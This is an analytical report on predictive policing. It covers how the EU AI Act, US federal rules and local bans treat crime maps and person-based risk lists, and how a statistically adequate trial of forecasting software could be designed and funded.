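In January 2021, the Oakland City Council prohibited the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Its *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) changed an existing law that sets out when city staff must notify a privacy commission or get the council's approval before acquiring or using surveillance technology. The council kept that process for other surveillance tools.

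### What the European Union prohibits

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use, prohibiting a few practices and setting conditions on a longer list of high-risk ones. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids companies to sell, and anyone to use, an AI system that predicts the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. National authorities enforce it, and *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

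The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. The Act's preamble lists examples of characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the rule took effect, require any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a system cannot avoid the ban just by adding one more piece of data. By the Commission's reasoning, a police tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status falls under the ban. A tool that scores children by the risk levels of their siblings,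 friends and parents probably does too.

The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to a crime. In the Commission's example, police suspect two men of planning an armed robbery because the men have discussed buying guns in online chat groups. Since police already have facts linking the men to the planned crime, they may use software that combines crime forecasts with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles.

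The Commission applies the exception broadly to people who already face charges or have a conviction. In one of its examples, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial uses a tool trained on age group, income, employment status and criminal history. Similar inputs would weigh toward banning a forecast about someone who was not under suspicion. The courtroom tool is exempt because the judge is considering facts about a particular case, although its score may be no more accurate.

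*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes OxRec, an algorithm of a kind that the ban permits. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 assessments a year. It relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and carried a risk of discrimination, and the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited a study of OxRec as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers.

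The prohibition covers criminal offences but not administrative ones, such as minor breaches that lead only to a civil penalty. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, but a system also used for law enforcement must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission does not say where national security ends and law enforcement begins.

*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Courts could therefore read "solely" more narrowly or broadly than the guidelines do.

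### Why crime maps escape both sets of rules

Article 5(1)(d) concerns predictions about people. The Commission says it does not cover forecasts about places. Its example of such a forecast is software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that police can decide where to patrol, which is almost exactly what PredPol did.

It would be natural to assume that such software is high-risk instead. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that a system which does not meet all the conditions for the ban will nevertheless be high-risk. That holds for many scores about individuals, but not for crime maps. The Act lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement, and the three that involve prediction or profiling all concern "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies:

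- the risk that a person will become a victim of crime
- the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that these three uses do not cover the mapping of locations, such as a forecast of burglary risk in a neighbourhood. The Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a help page for companies and public bodies, repeats the example. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and could change, but the list in the Act is exhaustive. Adding crime maps would require a formal change to the list, which the Commission can make only under certain conditions.

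If software scores a street and then uses that score to judge a man who lives there, the Commission treats the result as a prediction about the man. A police force that never used street scores to judge residents would stay outside the rules, even if it used a map of those scores to send every patrol to one poor neighbourhood. It would still have to obey discrimination laws, but the Act would not require it to test whether the map was accurate.

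Lawmakers chose to leave geographic systems out of the EU AI Act's ban on predictive policing. Fair Trials, which campaigns for fair criminal justice, says in *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* that the final text is much weaker than the version the European Parliament had voted for. It objects in particular that geographic systems were left out "despite evidence that these systems reinforce existing racism". The evidence that they do so is fairly good for drug crime but weaker for burglary and car theft.

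The Act's prohibition already applies, but police tools that count as high-risk do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for them, which include risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July and the new date is 2 December 2027.

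### Whether the Chicago list would be legal in Europe

Chicago's first list, 426 names drawn from a score that staff then reviewed, would be a hard case for Article 5(1)(d) if a European police force introduced it today.

The score estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide *victim*, and the ban covers only predictions that someone will commit an offence. If police used the list only to protect people, it would be classed as high-risk, which the Act allows. But Chicago's commanders received the names as "persons of interest", and the department itself said officers searched the list for suspects after shootings. The ban applies to the use of a system as well as its sale, so a regulator could treat this use as predicting offenders. The later scores more clearly predicted offending, because they were meant to show the risk of shooting someone or being shot.

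The next question is whether the prediction rested solely on profiling. The first model had only two inputs, both counts of a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests. That is close to the Commission's example of children who look dangerous because of whom they know. Police could answer that arrests are recorded facts and that the average person on the list had 19, but a shared arrest means only that officers once arrested two people together, and it doesn't tie either of them to a later shooting. The later scores counted even arrests that ended in acquittal.

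A police force would probably rely most on the staff review as a defence. But "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, so an official's approval does not change whether that condition is met. The exception does not clearly apply either, because it requires the human assessment to start from facts about a crime, and the review in Chicago started from the score.

The answer could therefore differ from person to person. A man added by staff because a witness had placed him at a shooting would be listed because of a fact about a crime, while a man left on the list because nobody had a reason to remove him would still be there because of his score. A regulator could tell these cases apart only if the police had recorded why each person was listed, and such records may not exist. The LASER database in Los Angeles, for example, had no detailed breakdown of points for most of the people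 in it.

The later Chicago scores would probably be illegal in Europe, and so would the first list if officers used it to look for offenders. Under the same rules, a police force could lawfully use the first list to send social workers to likely victims. This distinction fits the evidence reasonably well, since the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it.

LASER itself might fall outside the prohibition for a different reason. The Act applies to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which LASER's points formula appears to do. The prohibition could then cover a sophisticated model but not a crude points system that leads to the same visits.

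### Campaigns for wider limits in Britain and beyond

The AI Act does not bind police in Britain, where the civil liberties group Liberty is still campaigning for basic rules. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, it objects to "predictive policing" algorithms that forecast where and when crime will happen, who will commit it and who will be a victim of it. It asks the government to require independent testing before police use any AI system on the public and continuous monitoring afterwards, and to ban systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. It also wants a regulator, a named person responsible for every decision that uses AI, and a right for those affected to know about it and challenge it.

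Liberty proposes testing each system and banning those that fail. The tests would look for danger and discrimination, but the list of demands does not mention whether a system works. Software as inaccurate as Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield might pass if it sent few officers anywhere and treated neighbourhoods alike. Liberty's demand for a traceable record of each decision would help evaluators more, since the lack of one hampered the inspectors who examined LASER.

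Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (June 2026) calls on states to stop assessing, in policing, migration and social security, whether people are likely to break a law or rule. No test result would lift the ban. It would apply even when a human makes the final decision, and to hand-written rules as well as models trained on data, so it would cover both the Chicago list and LASER.

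Amnesty's definition refers to persons and groups, so it is less clear that the ban would cover a burglary map. *New technology, old injustice*, a 2025 report on European policing by the civil liberties group Statewatch, uses an Amnesty definition of predictive policing that includes places as well as people.

Amnesty International's case is partly about rights, including equality, privacy and the presumption of innocence. Amnesty also argues on scientific grounds that crime is too hard to measure for such predictions to work, so developers substitute something else, such as rearrest for reoffending. It concludes that the necessary data "does not and will never exist".

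The argument about substitutes works well against predictions of offending, because a model trained on arrests partly learns whom the police catch. It works less well against predictions in general. Heller and colleagues forecast who would be shot, and hospitals record almost all shooting victims. The people they ranked highest were shot far more often than the average resident. Amnesty's definition does not cover forecasts of victims, so its ban would probably not apply to that model.

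Amnesty International's full report, *Automating Suspicion* (2026), has a chapter arguing that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and a section arguing against relying on statistics to prove otherwise. If risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, a better trial or a fairer model would not change the conclusion. The claims about inaccuracy would support the case without being essential to it.

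The four examples in Amnesty's announcement come from parts of government other than policing: a Danish system for investigating benefit fraud, a French one for residence permits, a Dutch one for detecting fraud and an Australian one for recovering debts. The home visits in Pasco County would have been a closer example.

### The laws compared with the evidence

The table lists each system described so far, its strongest test, and its likely legal position in the EU. The last column is an interpretation, because no court or regulator has ruled on these systems under the Act.

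| System | Strongest test of its effect on crime or violence | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast maps, as in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia | Three randomized trials, with no clear benefit from the forecasts | Neither prohibited nor high-risk |
| Chicago's first list | A matched comparison of 426 people, too imprecise to rule out a benefit | High-risk as a forecast of victims, probably illegal as a forecast of offenders |
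| Chicago's later scores | None | Probably illegal |
| LASER's points | Studies of one division by a company that helped design it | Possibly outside the Act, because people wrote the rules |

The EU prohibited predictive lists of people, which have been tested in almost no trials, and left alone maps that forecast where crime will happen, which have been tested in the most. The Santa Cruz and Oakland bans do cover the maps. Neither approach seems to be a response to the trials. The EU's lawmakers would have had at least as much reason to act on maps as on lists if the weak results had persuaded them. If Santa Cruz had been following the trials, it might have noticed that they were too small to show that the forecasts failed.

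The EU's distinction between predicting who will offend and predicting where crime will happen makes more sense as a rule about rights. The Commission explains the ban by the principle in the Act's preamble that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and a burglary map does not judge any individual. A score can send deputies to a listed man's door, while a patrol car sent to a forecast street passes everyone who lives there. On that view, a trial showing that lists prevent violence would not make them acceptable.

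The Commission also gives practical reasons for the ban: predictions from historical data may reinforce bias, overlook a person's circumstances and damage trust in the police. The concern about bias applies to maps as well, so the exemption for them is hard to defend on that ground. Before the Act was final, campaigners warned lawmakers that police would disproportionately target "racialised people, communities and geographic areas", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*.

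Known harms played some part in the Act's ban. The Commission's example about children describes police registering them, making extra inspections and referring them to youth services. But the clearest evidence of harm, from Pasco County, came from journalists and a lawsuit that was settled several months after the Act was adopted.

### Whether anyone has checked what the bans did

No one seems to have evaluated any of these bans. Comparing crime in Santa Cruz before and after its June 2020 ban would be useless, because the police had stopped using the software in 2017 and the pandemic had just changed where people spent their days. A researcher would have to study the 2017 change instead, and a city that small has few burglaries to compare.

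The EU's prohibition is too recent to have much of a record. Authorities could enforce it from 2 August 2025, and about a year after the rule first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. Police may have withdrawn the illegal systems, they may never have had many, or nobody may have looked. Finding out which would take an inventory of the scores that police used before February 2025 and what became of each one.

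Judging the ban's effect would also require knowing what replaced the banned systems. After Chicago's risk scores ended, police kept contacting people they considered at risk, using names from other sources. If European forces do the same, the ban will have changed how they choose people, but perhaps not how many families they visit or how often they choose wrongly.

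## What would a trial good enough to base a decision on look like?

A good trial would compare the software with a map of the past year's crimes, send the same patrols to the areas each one flags, and run several times longer than the Los Angeles trial. A large city could run such a trial, but a small force could not do so alone. A cheaper accuracy test should come first, because in many places it would probably show that the software's advantage is too small to justify a trial.

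| Stage | What happens | Weakness in earlier audits | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent test | The software and a count of the past year's crimes each flag the same amount of land, and officers see neither map | In Los Angeles, the software competed with analysts who relied on a few days of crimes | The software catches no more crime than the count |
| Randomized trial | A lottery decides which map directs otherwise identical patrols | Shreveport's commands ran different programmes, and Philadelphia had no dedicated marked car without a forecast | The results rule out a gain worth having, or stops rise and crime does not fall |
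| Monitored use | A small random share of patrols goes to other places, for comparison | Chicago kept replacing its model, and evaluators studied only the first version | The gain disappears, for example after an update |

### The silent test

An evaluator should score the software and the year's count on the same days, using only crimes that victims reported. In Kent, Mohler and colleagues scored the algorithm and the analyst on the same days, but in Southwest Los Angeles they scored them on different days, which added noise.

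Testing both methods on the same crimes also reduces the number of crimes needed. Suppose the software catches 4.7 percent of crimes, the count catches 4.0 percent, and 3.5 percent fall inside both maps. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 2,700 shared crimes, compared with about 13,000 per method if each were tested on different crimes. The three Los Angeles divisions together recorded about 23 of the target crimes a day, so the shared test would take about four months. It would need no extra patrols.

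The silent test also shows how often the two maps disagree. In Southwest, only 9 percent of the algorithm's and the analyst's squares overlapped. A map based on a year's count would probably overlap with the algorithm's much more, since most of the algorithm's squares hardly moved from day to day. If the two maps shared 16 of their 20 squares, officers would go to nearly the same places with either map, and a field trial would have almost no difference to detect.

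After Shreveport, RAND recommended a similar check, in which future experiments would work out how the two kinds of map differ and how much that would change where officers go. It also suggested comparing the maps with officers' own predictions, which an evaluator could easily do by asking a few experienced officers to mark twenty squares before each shift.

### How many days the Los Angeles trial needed

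The Los Angeles figures give a rough idea of how large a field trial must be. Mohler and colleagues estimated 58.17 crimes per division per week without patrols in the boxes, or 8.31 a day. The standard model for counts of independent events is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. If each of the trial's two groups runs for n days, the difference between their daily averages has a variance of 2 × 8.31 / n.

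For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap with a two-sided 5 percent test, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error. That gives the number of days per arm:

n = 2.80² × 2 × 8.31 / gap² = 130 / gap²

A 7.4 percent fall is 0.615 crimes a day, and detecting it would take about 345 days per arm (130 / 0.615²). But the 7.4 percent is relative to having no patrols in the boxes, and the trial had no arm without patrols there.

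The gap between the algorithm and the analyst was smaller. Their estimated effects differed by 0.000512 crimes per minute of patrol, or 0.32 crimes a day at about 628 minutes of daily patrol, the amount behind the 7.4 percent figure. The trial needed about 1,300 days per arm to detect a gap that size reliably. It had 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days, which gave it about a one in four chance of detecting the gap.

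| What the trial must detect | Crimes per division per day | Days per arm | Duration in 3 divisions | Duration in all 21 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's patrols against no box patrols | 0.61 | 345 | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| Algorithm's boxes against the analyst's | 0.32 | About 1,300 | Over 2 years | 4 months |
| Algorithm's boxes against a better map that closes half that gap | 0.16 | About 5,100 | 9 years | 16 months |

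The last column assumes that the other divisions have similar amounts of crime. Even if the calculated length is five weeks, a trial should last a year to cover every season.

Daily crime counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts because of weather, holidays and burglars who strike several times in a week. The number of days a trial needs rises in proportion to the variance, so 50 percent more variance means 50 percent more days. The excess was apparently small in Los Angeles. The paper's standard errors imply that the variance of the daily counts was at most about 13 percent above their average, which would raise the 1,300 days to a little over 1,400.

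A trial with 1,300 days per arm would also make a finding of "no effect" useful. If the measured gap were zero, the data would rule out an advantage of more than about 3 percent for the software. A police chief could reasonably cancel a contract on that evidence.

Smaller forces cannot collect enough data alone. Shreveport's districts averaged about 1.6 property crimes a day each. If the city switched daily between the algorithm's map and the analyst's map in all six of its trial districts, it would need about six years to detect the same 4 percent gap between the two.

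### The same patrols in every arm

RAND mainly advised that both groups use the same specified tactics and the same amount of effort, so that only the source of the map differs. The Los Angeles trial came close because the same officers used both maps, but they spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analyst's. The difference may be due to chance, and given the trial's estimate of how much patrol reduces crime, it would account for only about 0.05 crimes a day. Requiring a fixed patrol time, such as fifteen minutes per box per shift, would remove the problem. Mohler and colleagues recommend tracking patrol time with the location devices in police cars, which are more precise than the call logs they used.

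An extra arm with ordinary policing would show whether patrolling any boxes helps. Mohler and colleagues rejected a control group with no police as impractical and unethical, but officers in this arm would still patrol and answer calls as usual. If the two map arms each ran for 1,300 days, only about 200 days of ordinary policing would be needed to detect a 7.4 percent fall in crime.

The trial should also switch maps within each area, as Los Angeles did, instead of keeping each district on one map. Taylor and Ratcliffe show why in their study of Philadelphia. The property crime phase there ended after 90 days because the police had to prepare for a visit by Pope Francis, but that was not why the result was inconclusive. By a standard formula, doubling the trial to 180 days would have raised its power only from 0.137 to 0.139, because extra days do not remove lasting differences between districts.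 Switching maps within each district does remove them, and each extra day then adds power.

Taylor and Ratcliffe also calculated how other changes would affect the trial's statistical power. Expanding the comparison to 23 districts in each group raised it to 0.32, and making the patrolled areas fifteen times larger raised it to 0.85. A simulation based on real crime records gave higher figures for both changes, but also indicated that a longer trial would not help. Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that future experiments need larger patrol areas.

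That conclusion depends on the generous assumption, used in both calculations, that a marked car would cut crime by 60 percent, the difference observed in the trial, however large its area. But a car covering 45 blocks would probably prevent less crime in each block than a car covering three. Taylor and Ratcliffe answer that, with areas that large, their simulation could detect even a 12 percent fall. They also warn that larger areas would put more residents under police scrutiny. Switching maps within districts avoids that added scrutiny, so it seems better to try first.

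Their most practical advice is to run such a simulation on a city's own crime records before the trial starts. A city that finds its trial would have a statistical power of only 0.2 can then look for partners, or skip the trial and save the money.

### Spillover between places and between days

If burglars move one street over, an evaluator who counts only crimes in the boxes will overstate the benefit. Counting crimes across a whole division catches the displacement but requires a much longer trial. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes held about 0.39 crimes a day. If patrols prevented a fifth of those, a trial would need about 1,000 days per arm to detect the drop inside the boxes and about 21,000 to detect it in the division's total.

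Philadelphia compromised by counting crime in the neighbouring squares too, which catches most crime that moves a short distance and keeps the noise down. An evaluator could report the division's total as well, without expecting it to be conclusive.

Patrols can also deter crime the next day, when officers may be using the other map. Mohler and colleagues point out that this contaminates both arms equally, but it still shrinks the gap between them. If a fifth of each patrol's effect arrived the next day, the measured gap would be a fifth smaller, and the trial would need over 50% more days.

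Switching maps weekly and ignoring the first day after each switch would avoid most of this, and would make the trial only about a sixth longer. But crime tends to be similar on days in the same week, for instance because one gang of burglars is active, so each day adds less information. Researchers can estimate how similar from old crime records.

### Measuring harm as well as crime

Patrol trials have mostly treated crime as the only outcome. A decision about the software also requires counts of stops, searches, arrests, uses of force and complaints, by race and by place. Mohler and colleagues said that detailed logs of what officers did were not feasible in a trial the size of theirs. Car location data and digital stop records would make such logs much easier to collect now.

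Some harms are easier to measure than the benefit. Los Angeles police have 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, or nearly 200 per division per day. If the daily counts followed a Poisson distribution, a trial would need about a month per arm to detect a 5 percent rise. Even with ten times the variance, it would need less than a year. A trial large enough to detect a small fall in crime would therefore easily detect a rise in stops.

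Complaints and uses of force are too rare for this, and many people who feel mistreated never complain. A survey of residents in the patrolled areas would help. At the National Academies workshop, Jens Ludwig and the former police chief Jim Bueermann called for regular measures of how communities feel about the police.

The evaluator should also count errors. For a map, this means counting wrong addresses and boxes drawn around police buildings, and measuring the share of boxes where nothing happened. For a list of people, it means counting out-of-date records and people who do not meet the force's own criteria. The evaluator should keep separate counts of crimes that police discover and crimes that are reported to them.

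### What to publish before the first patrol

A published protocol would have prevented some of the arguments about earlier results. It should name the main outcome, the area where evaluators will count crimes, and the smallest gap that would change the city's decision. The main result should be an intention-to-treat comparison, which the Los Angeles paper did not report.

The protocol should also set rules for stopping early. Evaluators who test the data five times at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A common remedy is to set the threshold at around p = 0.005 at the halfway point and just under 0.05 at the end. Stopping for harm can require less evidence. If police stops have clearly risen by the halfway point and crime shows no sign of falling, the city has little reason to continue.

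Whoever runs the analysis should have no stake in the product. The contract should give them the saved forecasts, the patrol data and a copy of the model, which Chicago's police did not have. The sociologist Sarah Brayne told the workshop that data-driven policing produces a great deal of information about policing itself, but that this information helps accountability only if independent researchers or overseers can get it. Bueermann suggested that the federal government write template data agreements, because few police chiefs have the expertise to negotiate their own.

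### After the trial

Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, describe a disagreement over when governments should assess an algorithm. Assessing it before adoption can prevent harm, but nobody yet knows how it will behave. A later assessment can use better information but may come after the harm. They suggest that algorithms that keep learning while in use could narrow this disagreement. Such a system makes some of its choices at random, so officials can keep estimating its effect and adjust or end it. They compare this with adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers assign fewer patients to a treatment as evidence grows that it does not work.

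In policing, that could mean sending one patrol in ten to a square drawn at random from the fifty highest-ranked. Those patrols would show whether the software's top choices still beat the alternatives, and would provide records from places it would not otherwise have selected. HunchLab varied its choices slightly at random in Philadelphia. If the software had also recorded each square's chance of selection, that variation could have produced evidence.

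Henderson and colleagues warn against copying such methods from online advertising, where feedback is fast and plentiful. In policing, a family may not discover a burglary until a week later, and a force sees too few burglaries to learn quickly. Random patrols can therefore help monitor a system that has passed a trial, but they cannot replace the trial.

### When a lottery would be wrong

Choosing between two patrol maps at random is fairly easy to defend, because nobody knows which one works better and the city has the same number of patrols either way. Residents cannot realistically consent one by one, so the city council should approve the trial in public, after hearing from the neighbourhoods most likely to get the patrols.

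Randomly assigning people is harder to justify. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, so a trial could not lawfully choose at random whom to stop. The law professor Andrew Ferguson argued at the workshop that even a forecast of high crime in an area should not count towards suspicion. Choosing homes at random would not justify unconstitutional visits like those to the plaintiffs in Pasco County.

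A lottery is a fair way to share out something useful and scarce, as in Chicago's jobs and therapy programme, which could not take everyone. Police should never use one to decide whether to warn someone about a specific threat. If officers know that a gang plans to shoot a man, they should tell him, and evaluators should leave him out of the trial.

Where a police force already makes lawful visits to people on a list, an evaluator could randomly choose some people for the force to stop visiting, so the trial would not bring anyone more police attention. If those people did no worse than the people still being visited, the force would have good reason to end the visits.

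Such a trial is practical only if the list is accurate. The 500 Chicagoans whom the newer model ranked highest had a 16.6 percent risk of being shot. To detect a programme that halved that risk, a trial would need about 245 people in each group, or nearly the whole list. Chicago's first list had 426 people with a 0.7 percent risk of homicide, and detecting a halving of that risk would take about 6,700 people in each group.

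### What official rules require before use

The closest thing to a testing requirement for crime forecasts in the United States applies only to federal agencies. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights or safety. In law enforcement, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it forecasts crime, assesses the risk posed by individuals, or tracks private vehicles over time in public places. The last of these seems to describe the Border Patrol's searches of number-plate records. An agency can argue that a particular use does not qualify, but having a human make the final decision is not enough to exempt it.

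Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the data, the cost, the effects on civil rights and the expected benefit compared with existing processes. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, offer appeals where appropriate, and reassess it after significant changes. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements unless they have a waiver.

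*OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that these rules closely resemble the Biden administration's, which President Trump had rescinded. An analyst quoted in the article sees a growing consensus on good practice, which makes the requirements more likely to survive a change of government.

OMB's rules cover crime maps, which the EU's rules leave out, and they rightly call for a comparison with existing processes. But an agency can support its answer with "qualitative analysis", and the rules set no minimum accuracy and require no control group. PredPol's silent tests against analysts would probably have satisfied them. An agency would not have to compare the system with a year's count of crimes unless it already used such a count. The reviewer also works for the agency that wants the system.

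Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum requirements, although agencies must follow them where practicable. This exemption is odd, because pilots are when agencies could most easily collect good evidence. The definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so LASER's points formula would probably be exempt, as it might be in Europe.

These rules don't cover city and county police, who bought most of the software. At the workshop, Ferguson suggested requiring police forces that receive federal grants to have plans for evaluation, auditing and controls. That would reach many local forces without a new law, because federal money paid for LASER, Chicago's scores and the Shreveport trial.

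### Who would pay, and how long it would take

Patrol time is likely to be the main cost. RAND's best estimates for Shreveport total about $404,000 for both groups, or $36 per officer-hour over 11,232 hours. A Los Angeles trial with 1,300 days per arm, and as much patrol per day as the original, would use about 25,000 patrol-hours. At Shreveport's 2012 rates, that would cost around $900,000 with one officer per car, or twice as much with two, not including the evaluators' pay. On-duty officers could do some of the patrols when they have time to spare, as they did in the original trial.

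Mohler and colleagues projected that, across Los Angeles, patrols directed by the algorithm would save about $9 million a year more than patrols directed by analysts. If a vendor believes that figure, a trial costing a tenth as much is well worth the money. But the $9 million includes losses to victims and costs to the courts, so a police department would recover only part of it. That is a good reason for national governments to pay most of the trial's cost. Vendors could contribute to a common fund, provided they do not choose the evaluators.

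Several medium-sized cities could share one trial. Taylor and Ratcliffe doubt that adding cities would help much, but their calculation assumed that the lottery assigned whole districts. If every city switched maps within its own districts, each would add useful days of data. At the workshop, the criminologist David Weisburd said that police forces often adopt programmes on the strength of a single study, a problem that a joint trial would also address.

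The whole process would take about three years, including a year for planning and the silent test, at least a year of patrols, and time for analysis. Analysis has been slow in past trials. Shreveport's results came out two years after its trial, and Philadelphia's main paper came out about four years after its last patrol. Software can change completely in that time, so the contract should require a first report within six months of the last patrol.

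Philip Lukens, a former police chief, told the workshop that officials should weigh any requirement for validation against the urgency of public safety. Police already have hot spot policing to use in the meantime, so waiting for the trial should do the public little harm. His argument would be strong if they had no alternative.

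## What standard of evidence should decide between regulating, restricting and prohibiting?

A trial good enough to show whether a forecasting system works takes about three years, and governments have to decide what police may do in the meantime. They can regulate a use by allowing it under rules, restrict it to trials or certain purposes, or prohibit it. People who have studied predictive systems disagree about which to choose when the evidence is weak. Some think certain uses are wrong whatever a trial shows (the rights standard). Others would bar a use until its makers prove that it helps (the approval standard), allow it until someone shows that it harms (the caution standard), or judge it against the human practice it replaces (the comparison standard).

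### The case for each standard

Amnesty International makes the fullest case for the rights standard. It argues that risk profiling makes people suspects because they resemble past offenders, without any sign that they have done wrong. Human review before the final decision comes too late, because the system has already singled the person out.

Amnesty applies this principle to a risk profile that the Dutch education ministry used to choose which students to check for misuse of grants. Those checks found misuse in 28 to 39 percent of cases, compared with under 4 percent for random checks, and the ministry called the profile effective. It later concluded that the profile was discriminatory. Amnesty argues that the higher detection rate could never have justified the unequal treatment, and that more than 60 percent of the checks wrongly put students under suspicion.

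Amnesty also makes a legal argument about the burden of proof. Under human rights law, a state that treats people differently on grounds such as race must show a good reason. The Czech authorities once used tests to place Roma children in special schools, and experts disputed whether the tests were sound. The European Court of Human Rights held that the test results could not justify the difference in treatment, so scientific doubt counted against the government.

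Other supporters put the point more simply. A 2022 report by the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that "predictive policing violates human dignity". About three quarters of British police forces use technology to try to predict crime, and Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* concludes that British forces are breaching the country's human rights obligations.

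The approval standard is modeled on drug regulation, as Jens Ludwig's proposed agency for police technology would be. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about them on that prediction. The paper identifies 47 examples and examines eight of the most consequential, including software for bail, hiring and child protection.

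They looked for seven flaws in each system:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The thing the system measures, such as arrests, may be a poor stand-in for what matters.
- The data may come from a different population.
- People's lives are hard to predict.
- The system may work worse for some groups.
- People may have no practical way to challenge the result.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

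Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They argue that the flaws come from the method itself, so a new system will probably have them too. They would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer has dealt with 27 questions about the flaws, whereas at present campaigners have to prove harm one system at a time.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why a seller's own accuracy claims aren't enough. In 2017, Epic, a health technology company, released software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the software. A 2021 study they cite measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

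R Street supports the caution standard. Crime is concentrated in a few places and among a few people, so a short-staffed force gains a lot from knowing where to look. R Street argues that biased records are a reason to audit the tools rather than abandon them. It points to evaluations in five American cities where crime fell after police or other services acted on risk terrain maps. Its conditions for using the tools include independent validation, bias audits, outside oversight and a human who makes the final decision.

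Those conditions are stricter than the phrase "adopt with caution" suggests. R Street also says that taxpayers should not pay for these tools without independent evidence that they work. Read literally, that is close to the approval standard for any tool a city has to buy, except that R Street already considers the more transparent methods good enough to use.

Supporters of the comparison standard start from the flaws in human decisions. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects the evidence on American courts. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In a New Jersey study, judges' predictions of who would reoffend had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. Louisiana judges gave sentences about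 6 percent longer after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost a game.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) adds that people often don't know why they made a decision, so nobody can prove that they discriminated. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with one fact about a person changed and see whether the answer changes. The paper says this works only if the law makes developers keep the training data and other components. It also cites an estimate that if an algorithm chose whom to detain, New York could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, and Black and Hispanic people would benefit most.

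Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the returns on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In every field they found a "free lunch", meaning large benefits at no net cost to the government. They still don't recommend adopting the systems everywhere, but they want much more funding to develop and carefully evaluate them.

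### The verdicts on Shreveport, Chicago and Pasco County

The table applies each standard to three programmes. The verdicts are inferences from what each standard's supporters have written, since most of them have not judged these programmes.

| Standard | Shreveport's forecast maps | Chicago's first list | Pasco County's home visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Prohibited under Amnesty's proposal | Prohibited as a list of suspects | Prohibited |
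| Approval | Trials only, because no trial has shown a clear benefit | Barred, because nobody had tested it | Barred, because nobody had tested it |
| Caution | Allowed with audits, because the trial found no clear harm | Allowed in 2013, then suspended once studies found more police contact and no clear protection | Allowed until the harm became known, then prohibited |
| Comparison | Allowed, if the forecast maps are cheaper than ordinary ones | Undecided, because nobody compared the list with names officers would have picked | Prohibited, because property crime fell about as much in neighbouring areas |

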